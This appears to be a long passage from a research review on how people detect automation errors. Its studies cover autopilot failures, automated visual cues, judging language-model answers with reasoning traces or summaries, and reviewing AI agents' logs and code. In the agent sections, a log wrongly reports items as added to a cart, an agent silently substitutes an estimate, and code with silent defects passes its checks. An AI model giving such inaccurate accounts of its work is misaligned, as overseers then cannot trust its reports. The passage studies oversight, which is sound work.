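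Poor information lowered the pilots' trust in the aid, and showing them more of its processing restored that trust. The pilots had to judge the aid's plans, and for that task the lower trust was justified. The restored trust could be reasonable if they were also judging the processing, which may have been sound. But if a display raises trust without making poor information easier to detect, pilots lose one of the few reasons they have to look further.

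Dorneich and colleagues warn that pilots need time and attention to process the extra information, and that designers should weigh its benefits against the added workload. Pilots relied on the top plan when they were already busy, so they would have had the least time for the details when they most needed them.

Whether a closer look can help depends on the source of the error. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) varied this source in two experiments, with 208 and 163 people. Participants decided whether to close a school, which had to close if at least six inches of snow fell. They received an automated forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, either alone or with raw weather data.

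In the first experiment, the forecasts were wrong because weather is hard to predict. The raw data agreed with even the wrong forecasts, so nobody could find the errors by comparing the two. In the second experiment, the forecasting program made calculation mistakes, so the raw data could conflict with its forecast. The vehicle task resembled the second experiment because the map showed the storm that the Recommender had left out.

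Participants trusted the forecasts highly with or without the raw data. They trusted the more reliable forecast more, depended on it more and made better decisions with it, but still depended on it less than they should have. Short found only trends suggesting that raw data helped most when the forecast was less reliable. These trends agree with the income-prediction and vehicle experiments, where extra details mainly helped people use a less reliable system. They only weakly support the idea that raw data help people catch miscalculations, because they concern the forecast's reliability and not the source of the error.

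### Failures that give a weak signal

*Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) compared two kinds of autopilot failure in a Boeing 707-720B simulator. Eighteen professional pilots each flew 39 approaches of the kind used for landing in very poor visibility. In a passive failure, the autopilot stopped responding to its inputs in either pitch (nose up or down) or roll. In a "softover" failure, it slowly moved the controls the wrong way, so that the nose, for example, rose or fell by a quarter of a degree per second.

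Pilots failed to notice 39 of 216 passive failures within 30 seconds, compared with 5 of 216 softover failures. After a passive failure, the aircraft drifts off its path only as the effects of wind and small existing errors accumulate. The pilot also has to distinguish this drift from the normal effects of turbulence and the autopilot's usual corrections. The pilot must notice that a correction is missing, much as a reviewer must find a software defect that passes every test.

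The researchers also varied the warnings. At the first level, pilots had only the small flags on their instruments, which did not appear for autopilot failures. The second level added a master caution light, and the third added a panel that showed the failed axis (pitch or roll). The warning system was always right but took five seconds to detect an autopilot failure. There were 72 failures of each kind at each level.

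| | Flags only | Caution light | Caution light and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive failures missed | 21 | 16 | 2 |
| Softover failures missed | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong responses to passive failures | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms in the passive condition | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Response time, passive | 15.7 s | 14.3 s | 8.4 s |
| Response time, softover | 7.2 s | 6.8 s | 7.2 s |

Pilots missed 22% of passive failures even though an accurate caution light was on. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, reports that misses decreased when pilots had a caution light, but Vreuls and colleagues saw "no meaningful improvement". They suspected that pilots were guessing more, since wrong responses and false alarms rose slightly as misses fell.

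A rough calculation supports them. The researchers expressed false alarms as a percentage of the 72 trials, and on that basis d′ was about 2.5 without the light, 2.4 with it and 4.1 with the panel. In the fault-finding convention, c fell from about 0.7 to 0.4 with the light, so pilots were more willing to report a failure but no better at recognising one. These values rest on one to four false alarms at each level, so only the large gain from the panel deserves much confidence.

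The light was accurate but helped little because it came on for instrument failures as well as autopilot failures, and the pilot still had to find out which had occurred. The evidence for a passive failure was also as faint as before. Vreuls and colleagues add that the light was on the same display as lights for normal events, such as the start of each stage of the landing. The panel, by contrast, removed the need to search, and the pilot could disconnect the failed axis by pressing the red light that identified it.

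The results for instrument failures fit this explanation. Most of these failures raised a flag on the instrument, so a pilot who saw the caution light could look for a clear sign of the cause. Pilots missed 30 of 216 instrument failures with flags only, 21 with the caution light and nine with the panel. Wrong responses also fell, from 55 to 42 to 29, whereas they had risen slightly for passive failures. An alert may therefore be more useful when the information behind it is easy to read. However, practice could explain some of the improvement, because every pilot first flew the approaches without a caution light.

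Practice is a less likely explanation for the panel's effect on passive failures. Half of the pilots used the caution light first and half used the panel first, yet the results with the light and the panel differed greatly. The pilots knew that failures would occur and were constantly looking for them, so they would probably miss more in ordinary flights, where failures are rare.

### What a slow response costs

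The delay matters because a faint failure becomes easier to see only as its effects get worse. The autopilot failures in the simulator began below 450 feet. Without a caution light, the aircraft descended an average of 146 feet before pilots responded to a passive failure, compared with 68 feet for a softover failure. With the panel, the average for passive failures fell to 80 feet. The panel did not reduce the height lost in softover failures, because pilots detected those about as quickly as the warning system did.

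The aircraft's tilt was a poor guide to how far it had strayed. By the time pilots responded to roll failures, the aircraft had tilted by an average of 8.8 degrees after a softover failure and 3.2 degrees after a passive one. But without a caution light, the passive failures had moved the aircraft nearly 30 feet further from the runway's centreline, twice as far as the softover failures had, because the smaller tilt had lasted longer.

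Later simulator studies found similar differences in response times. Gawron summarises two experiments by Beringer and colleagues, with 29 and 24 pilots.

| Failure | Range of response times |
|---|---|
| Pitch drifting at 0.2 degrees per second (1996) | 21 to 85 seconds |
| Roll at 6 degrees per second (1996) | 12 to 54 seconds |
| Slow drift of the attitude indicator (1997) | 13 to 263 seconds |
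| Roll at 12 to 15 degrees per second (1997) | 1 to 5 seconds |

The ranges for the two 1996 failures overlap, so some pilots noticed the slow drift before others dealt with the faster roll. The longest delay came with the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level. A drifting indicator is harder to catch than a drifting aircraft because the instrument that would normally reveal the problem is wrong, so the pilot has to compare it with other instruments. In a much smaller study, Gai and Curry tested two pilots with errors in the airspeed indicator or in the display of the aircraft's position on its descent path. The pilots detected larger errors faster.

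Someone who watches an autopilot also misses information they would get by steering. In experiments by Kessel and Wickens, people following a moving target with a joystick detected changes in the controls faster and more accurately than people watching an automatic system do the same task. Kessel and Wickens thought the feel of the joystick explained the difference, but they could not confirm this because removing the stick's resistance did not make detection worse.

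Pilots in landing simulators showed the opposite pattern. In a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, professional pilots missed failures only when they were steering the failed axis by hand. In the 707 simulator, pilots missed two of 216 instrument failures while the autopilot was flying, but 58 of 432 when an earlier autopilot failure had forced them to steer one axis by hand. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the instrument failure in the manual cases was always the second failure. Rouse suggested that steering helps when it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to notice them. Target tracking met both conditions better than landing an airliner did.

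### When the evidence is poor but a cue is available

A fogged camera or a blurred X-ray makes everything in the picture harder to judge. If an automated cue also marks the likely target, the supervisor can either examine the picture more carefully or follow the cue. Following it more often can be the most accurate policy, because in the earlier formula the best cut-off, c, becomes more negative as d′ falls, which means accepting more cues. The next table applies the formula to a cue that is right 83% of the time, assuming that poor visibility affects only the supervisor.

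| Supervisor's d′ | Best c | Right cues accepted | Wrong cues rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.53 | 98% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | −0.79 | 96% | 58% | 90% |
| 1 | −1.59 | 98% | 14% | 84% |

A supervisor with a poor view should therefore accept nearly every cue, and will miss nearly all of the cue's errors. Such a supervisor weighs the evidence correctly but is only about one percentage point more accurate than the cue alone.

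The advice changes if the fog also affects the automated system. If the supervisor's sensitivity (d′) is 1 and the cue is right only 60% of the time, the best response criterion (c) is about −0.4, and a supervisor using it would reject 54% of wrong cues. A computer-vision system often works from the same image as the person, so poor visibility may make both less accurate. Supervisors who know only the cue's average accuracy could then rely on it most in poor visibility, when it is least accurate.

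Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, studied wrong cues in a visual search. Each of their 56 participants saw a target object and then looked for it among 48 objects around a room, either without help or with a cue in a head-mounted display. The three cues were an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, and a picture of the target that stayed in view. The cue was wrong on 17% of trials for one group and always right for the other.

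The researchers modelled the time to find a target without a cue as

search time = a + nT/2

where n is the number of other objects, T is the time to inspect each one, and a covers confirming the target and responding. On average, people find the target halfway through the search, hence the division by two. An accurate arrow reduces the time to a + T, because only one object needs inspection. In an earlier experiment with accurate cues, the researchers estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.29 seconds. The arrow saved about five seconds, the map four and the picture one.

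With an arrow, people spend most of the remaining time confirming the target and responding, so someone in a hurry can save more time mainly by confirming less carefully. The results suggest that people did this. The arrow and map were more effective than the picture, both overall and when the cue was right. But when the cue was wrong, people more often followed the most effective cue without examining the objects carefully.

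People may have followed the arrow blindly because it was easier to follow than the picture, because it gave them poorer evidence for checking, or both. With the arrow, they had to compare the object with their memory of the target, while the picture kept the target's appearance in view. The experiment did not separate these two explanations. Showing the arrow together with the picture would help to do so.

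Warden and colleagues describe an earlier military experiment by Yeh and colleagues with a similar result. Soldiers looked for hostile targets using a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a head-mounted display helped them more than a hand-held display when the cue was right, but hindered them more when the cue pointed to something that was not a target. The arrow also made them less likely to notice other important threats that had no cue.

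A related difficulty is that advice is more likely to be wrong near a decision threshold. In Short's school task, a forecast of four inches when six fall leads to the wrong decision, while a forecast of three inches when five fall does no harm, although both are wrong by two inches. If forecasts are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two inches, advice to keep the school open would be wrong about 40% of the time when the forecast is 5.5 inches, and only about 2% of the time when it is two inches. People are also least able to correct the advice from their own reading of the data in close cases.

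People do not always rely more on an aid in difficult cases. In the ship-collision task, students followed less advice on the hardest problems, even when the aid did not signal low confidence. The pilots choosing where to divert may have had less warning, because a plan can look sound even when data are missing. This could explain why they tended to accept the top plan, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

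There is only indirect evidence that a poor view makes people miss more of a cue's errors. Warden and colleagues did not vary the clarity of the scene, and in the ship task the aid became less reliable as the problems became harder. A direct test would show people sharp and blurred versions of the same images, with the same correct and incorrect cues.

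## Judging a language model's answer with its reasoning hidden, summarised or shown

A person judging a language model's answer may see the answer alone, or with the model's raw reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, or an explanation that a model wrote once the answer was final. The summary and the explanation can look alike, but the summary condenses text that came before the answer, while the explanation is new text that may have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

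### What companies show their users

In March 2026, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users summaries of the models' reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw reasoning, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026). Company documents mostly agree with this. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses o3 and o4-mini, gives safety as the reason for showing users only summaries. Developers can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models themselves and read the raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out such access "for the time being" for the models the company hosts.

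Anthropic has shown developers less of its models' reasoning over time. Developers received the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only a summary from the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). (The March list has developers receiving raw reasoning from Claude Opus 4, which appears to be a mistake.) For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the reasoning text from developers by default and supplies a summary on request. A program built on these models therefore shows its users only the answer unless the developer requests the summary.

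Even a raw trace may omit something that the model's answer depended on, and so can an explanation written afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into models' traces telling them to leave an obvious name, such as Einstein, out of a list of great scientists. The models usually left it out, but when the researchers asked why, most of the replies gave unrelated reasons.

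### The verifiability argument

Researchers worried about persuasive explanations before reasoning traces became common. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Other researchers tried to make people think harder before accepting advice, which reduced overreliance but did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and builds on Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, because they rarely let the person verify the answer.

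Someone who accepts every answer is exactly as accurate as the AI, and can do better only by rejecting some of its wrong answers. To do that, they need evidence that looks different when the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the evidence was a route through a maze, which anyone can check. A worked solution to a maths problem helps only readers who know the maths. Other readers can't judge the solution any better than the answer, and both come from the same AI.

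On this view, traces should help competent readers catch errors but do little for readers who can't follow them. The experiments only partly fit that prediction.

### Five ways of presenting the same answers

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who would struggle to check the answers, so they recruited high school graduates online. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, four of which the model DeepSeek R1 had solved correctly. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

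The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only R1's answer, one also saw its raw trace, and one saw a summary of the trace, which another model wrote in under 250 words. The last two groups saw explanations that a third model wrote afterwards. For one group, the researchers told the model to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For the other, they told it to argue both for and against the answer.

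One problem was an integral that a symmetry rule makes much easier, and R1's answer was correct. Its reasoning trace contains the rule, then a doubt about whether the rule always holds, then a proof. The summary includes the rule but not the doubt. The case against the answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as a wrong sign in one step, but doesn't identify any in R1's solution.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
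|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that traces and their summaries can make wrong answers harder to detect. They also write that traces increased "false trust", their term for the share in the last column.

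Their figures do not support this reading of the traces. People accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the trace, and slightly less often with the summary. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones when they see nothing else. That is plausible, but it means the trace gave people some information they could use to judge the answer. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did, by four percentage points.

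The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left error detection at 46%, much as the fuller display did in the vehicle experiments. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen too, to about 70%. Calculated from the pooled rates, d′ was about 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with arguments for and against. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. It is therefore doubtful that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the researchers maintain.

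Their best evidence that the reasoning persuaded people comes from asking participants whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 36% of the others. But they were asked this after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. The ratings were also somewhat related to whether the answers were correct, since the published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others.

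None of these differences is precise. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. A rough 95% interval for the trace's effect on wrong acceptances runs from 14 points fewer to 14 points more, which is consistent with the harm that Palod and colleagues describe. For the two-sided arguments, the interval runs from 21 points fewer to 7 points more. The trace's effect on right answers is a little clearer, with an interval of 2 to 28 points. All three intervals should be wider, because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other.

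The paper's tables also disagree slightly. One gives the acceptance rate for right answers as 76.0% with the trace and 60.9% with the answer alone, rather than 75.0% and 60.4%. These percentages fit totals of 92, 96 and 100 judgements, so the tables may leave out different participants. The paper also ranks the two-sided arguments above the trace, at 0.606 to 0.589, on a score that penalises accepting wrong answers more than rejecting right ones. But recalculating the trace's score from the other figures in the same table gives about 0.608, which makes the two practically equal.

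### Readers who know the subject and readers who don't

Before seeing R1's answer to a problem, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
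| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Explanation for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer gained nothing from extra text. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for readers who are unsure of themselves, and these worked best among people who thought they might solve the problem. But among people who could not solve it, the raw trace gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. The figures in the first column rest on very few judgements (61.5% could be eight out of 13), and people placed themselves in these categories, so the ranking of formats within a column could easily change in a larger study.

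The results in the last column fit poorly with the verifiability argument, since the people least able to check a solution were 12 points more accurate with the trace than without it. They may have noticed cruder signs of trouble, such as repeated false starts. Even with the trace, they were right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zhu and colleagues tested more capable readers, 19 undergraduates who had all passed a maths and reading test. Each student judged 16 answers to competition problems, eight with the model's justification and eight without it. They were right 80.9% of the time with the justification and 83.6% without it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. Justifications raised accuracy from 55% to 85% when the judges were language models that had to decide without reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues infer that a justification helps when it provides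 information the judge would not otherwise have, which also fits the first column of the table above.

Whether the text contains such information depends on the model that wrote it. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, again with language models as judges, and found that the more accurate models' justifications tended to be harder to judge, mainly when the answer was wrong. If human readers have the same difficulty, the signs of trouble they could see in R1's traces may be rarer in stronger models' traces.

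Two changes to the justifications helped the judges. For maths problems, the researchers compared the solution with the same model's other attempts and rewrote it to highlight the inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. Both changes added information from outside the original solution, like the validity information that helped people judge alarms. Rewriting justifications in a different style, or adding words that expressed the right degree of confidence, did not help.

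### Arguments for and against an answer

Showing arguments both for and against an answer is appealing because readers who see only the case for it have to think of the objections themselves. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw the answer alone, but they judged more answers correctly.

The benefit of two-sided arguments over the trace depends on how often the model is wrong. When half of the answers were wrong, people were equally accurate with either. If only 10% were wrong and people still accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates, they would be right 72% of the time with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. For every 100 answers, the two-sided arguments would prevent less than one undetected error compared with the trace, and lead people to reject between six and seven more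 correct answers. The two-sided arguments would then be the better choice only if an undetected error did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer.

A model asked to argue against a right answer has to invent objections, as it did for the integral. If its objections to wrong answers are just as general, the reader learns little about which answers to doubt. The experiment can't separate the effect of an objection that identifies the actual mistake from the effect of a reminder that the answer may be wrong. A sixth group given a standard warning would have helped.

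### Rearranging the trace

Other researchers have tried to make reasoning traces easier to check. They mostly used school-level problems that participants could solve themselves, which is where the verifiability argument predicts a benefit.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check ten solutions each. Some read plain text, while the others used one of three interactive versions that presented the same steps as highlighted text, simple code or a diagram.

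| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The second column is better evidence, because naming the faulty step takes more than general suspicion. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment hardly measured needless rejections. The paper also prints the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and response times, probably through a copying error, but it gives separate figures for the comparisons between individual formats. All three interactive versions listed the problem's key numbers beside the solution, which may have helped as much as the rearranged steps.

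In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people six versions of GPT-5's solution to the same problem, some with a planted error. They found an advantage for plain text.

| Format | Planted error located | Correct version wrongly flagged | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no working | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
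| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The format that most people preferred, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for locating errors. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as best for pinpointing errors, but it produced the most false alarms. These percentages come from very few judgements, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could be two false alarms against five. Participants could also compare the six versions, which someone who receives a single answer cannot do, and they were looking for a faulty step rather than deciding whether to accept a final answer.

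*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports a similar gap between how much people liked a format and how well they performed with it. The experiment used mistakes a model had made on its own, and half of the initial answers were wrong. Of the 80 participants in the analysis, 37 saw solutions divided into self-contained steps with labels and clickable links between them, and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step text. Participants rated the redesigned solutions as more useful and easier to use, but judged 62% of answers correctly with the redesigned solutions and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that chance could explain.

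Schröppel also reports that only 13 of the 37 people given the redesigned solutions ever recognised a mistake in an initial answer, compared with 24 of the 43 given ordinary text. This difference is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is the opposite of what the redesign was meant to achieve.

The three experiments may have had different results because Zhou and colleagues changed only how the solution was displayed, while the other two experiments changed its text. Schröppel's self-contained steps made solutions about three times as long. Extra text gives readers more to check, and labels such as "plan" or "goal" don't show which step is wrong.

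### Shorter traces and marked errors

Summaries are shorter than raw reasoning traces, and readers find them easier to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated one of four kinds of reasoning on five-point scales. Raw R1 traces scored about 3.4 for how easy they were to follow, and summaries scored about 4.5. People also rated the raw traces as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.87 for summaries.

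In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the summaries were easier to read than the raw traces but did not improve people's judgements. People accepted fewer right answers with the summary than with the raw trace, and only slightly fewer wrong ones. A summary can leave out words that would have warned the reader. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues describe an R1 trace about a baseball player's 1977 season in which some figures first appear with phrases like "but I'm not sure". Later steps restate the same figures as facts, though nothing in between confirms them. A summary that took the figures from the later steps would omit the doubt. The summaries in these experiments came from a small general-purpose model, so the ones that companies show could be better or worse.

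People may detect errors best in answers of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of them wrong. People rejected an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, compared with 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. The 95% intervals are wide (36% to 71% for medium length) and overlap. Each question had an answer of only one length, so the seven wrong answers were split across the three lengths, and the medium ones may have had more obvious mistakes.

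The low detection rates are more informative than the differences between lengths because of how the researchers planted the errors. They changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so each wrong answer contradicted the analysis printed above it. A careful reader could have found the error without knowing anything about the subject, yet people still missed about half of the errors or more.

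Marking suspicious steps in a reasoning trace might help readers find errors. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, that checks the facts and logic in a trace and colours doubtful steps red. In tests on 13 traces, it flagged 80% of the faulty steps on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Users therefore need time to check each flag, and the tool helps by displaying the evidence behind it. Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the researchers did not compare them with people reading plain traces, so it is unknown whether the tool helped them find more errors.

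### Showing the source in place of the reasoning

When a model answers questions about a document, people can check its answers against the relevant passages instead of an account of its reasoning. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking answers that an AI had drawn from reference texts: the full text, passages retrieved by a search tool, and a language model's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. People judged the answers about as well with the passages as with the full text, and worked faster. They were also fast with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, particularly when the answers were long.

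Palod and colleagues describe a related 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Many of the problems in the trace experiments have no source to consult because they are calculations, which people can check only by redoing them.

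## Reviewing an AI agent's work from logs, summaries and test results

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Its supervisor often does something else while it runs and comes back to finished work. Unlike a reasoning trace for a single answer, an agent's log describes actions that should have changed something outside the model. The supervisor can therefore check the log against the result, for example by opening the shopping cart the agent was supposed to fill.

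### Where an error disappears

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser. One participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

An agent leaves several kinds of record, and most of them could not have exposed this error.

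| Record | What it contains | Could it reveal the missing item? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps proposed before the work starts | No, because the error comes later |
| Action log | The agent's description of each step | No, because it lists three items as added |
| Summary | A shorter account of a group of steps | Not if it follows the log |
| Screenshots | The browser at regular intervals | Yes, if one shows the whole cart |
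| Test result, where there is one | Whether the work passed set checks | Only if a test counts the items |
| Final answer | The result and a short account of the process | Not if it follows the log |
| The cart itself | The actual result | Yes |

The supervisor can't detect the error from the action log, which lists an item as added even though it never reached the cart. A longer log would not help, because a more detailed description of adding the item would be just as false. The supervisor needs to check the log against something other than the agent's own report, in this case the cart or a picture of it.

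Other errors are omissions, which a log of actions does not record. Participants also asked the agent to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. In most of the runs that went wrong, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. A third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 completed runs, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

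The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. The request didn't specify where the family lived, so whether the assumption was correct depended on the family. Only two participants noticed it, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

### Long logs and three shorter displays

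These tasks come from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants in the first study ran all three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Errors remained in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations. These figures depend on both the agent's mistakes and the participants' failure to correct them, so they are not error detection rates.

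Participants found the logs long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result and opened the log only if something seemed wrong. Reviewing this way can catch an absurd total, but not a plausible one that the agent calculated from an estimated ticket price.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand from real runs. Each participant judged nine finished answers, three with each display, and could always open the full log. Two of the three answers for each display were wrong.

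- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed what a right answer required, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers | Times people turned to the full log |
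|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes | 4 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes | 2 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes | 8 |

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows the same sensible steps whether or not the agent carried them out properly. The specification directs attention to the result, and its list of assumptions can also reveal a choice the agent made without asking, such as where it assumed the family lives.

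The ranking is weak evidence, though. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, and a rough 95% interval for the specification's advantage over the flowchart runs from −2 to 54 percentage points. Each display also had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. For some tasks the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict. People using the specification also spent longest and went back to the full log most often, so they may have found the errors through that extra checking.

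Participants ranked the full log last among the displays for general preference but first for helping them check an answer.

### Faster checking without more errors found

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could use a browser freely with either interface.

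Correct verdicts rose from 73% to 77%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, but their averages for each kind of verdict fit the counts in the first two rows of the table below.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
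| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found the same number of errors with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more right answers. With only 24 wrong answers for each display, the data are still compatible with a change of 28 points in either direction in the share of errors found.

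The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The effect was 0.18 for accuracy and −0.65 for the time people took to reject wrong answers. The 95% interval for time ran from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so even the gain in speed is uncertain. The effect on confidence in wrongly accepted answers was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

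The change in confidence may matter more than the 41 seconds saved. With the ordinary log, people were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. A supervisor using the ordinary log could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again.

The ticks probably raised participants' confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect, although they did not test the interface without them. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the log recorded it as met, even if the record was false. In the pizza order, a green tick would have appeared beside the three items. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

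In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that designers build displays around what the agent processes instead of what a supervisor needs to understand. The specification was meant to address the supervisor's needs, but it still took its facts from the agent.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can test an agent's code, a source of evidence that the pizza order lacked. A test does not depend on the agent's description of its work, but it covers only certain cases. Tests can therefore miss silent defects, which are errors in finished work that no failed test, warning or other visible sign reveals.

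Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect and passed the checks that participants had to run before moving on. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and produced a comment pointing out the problem. All participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

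One task was to calculate what each gym member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds, so if a member paid $50 and got $50 back, it gave a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this error, but testing a refund or reading the code carefully would.

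Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The other 43 attempts failed at different points.

| How the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a real requirement, but not the one that failed | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
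| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

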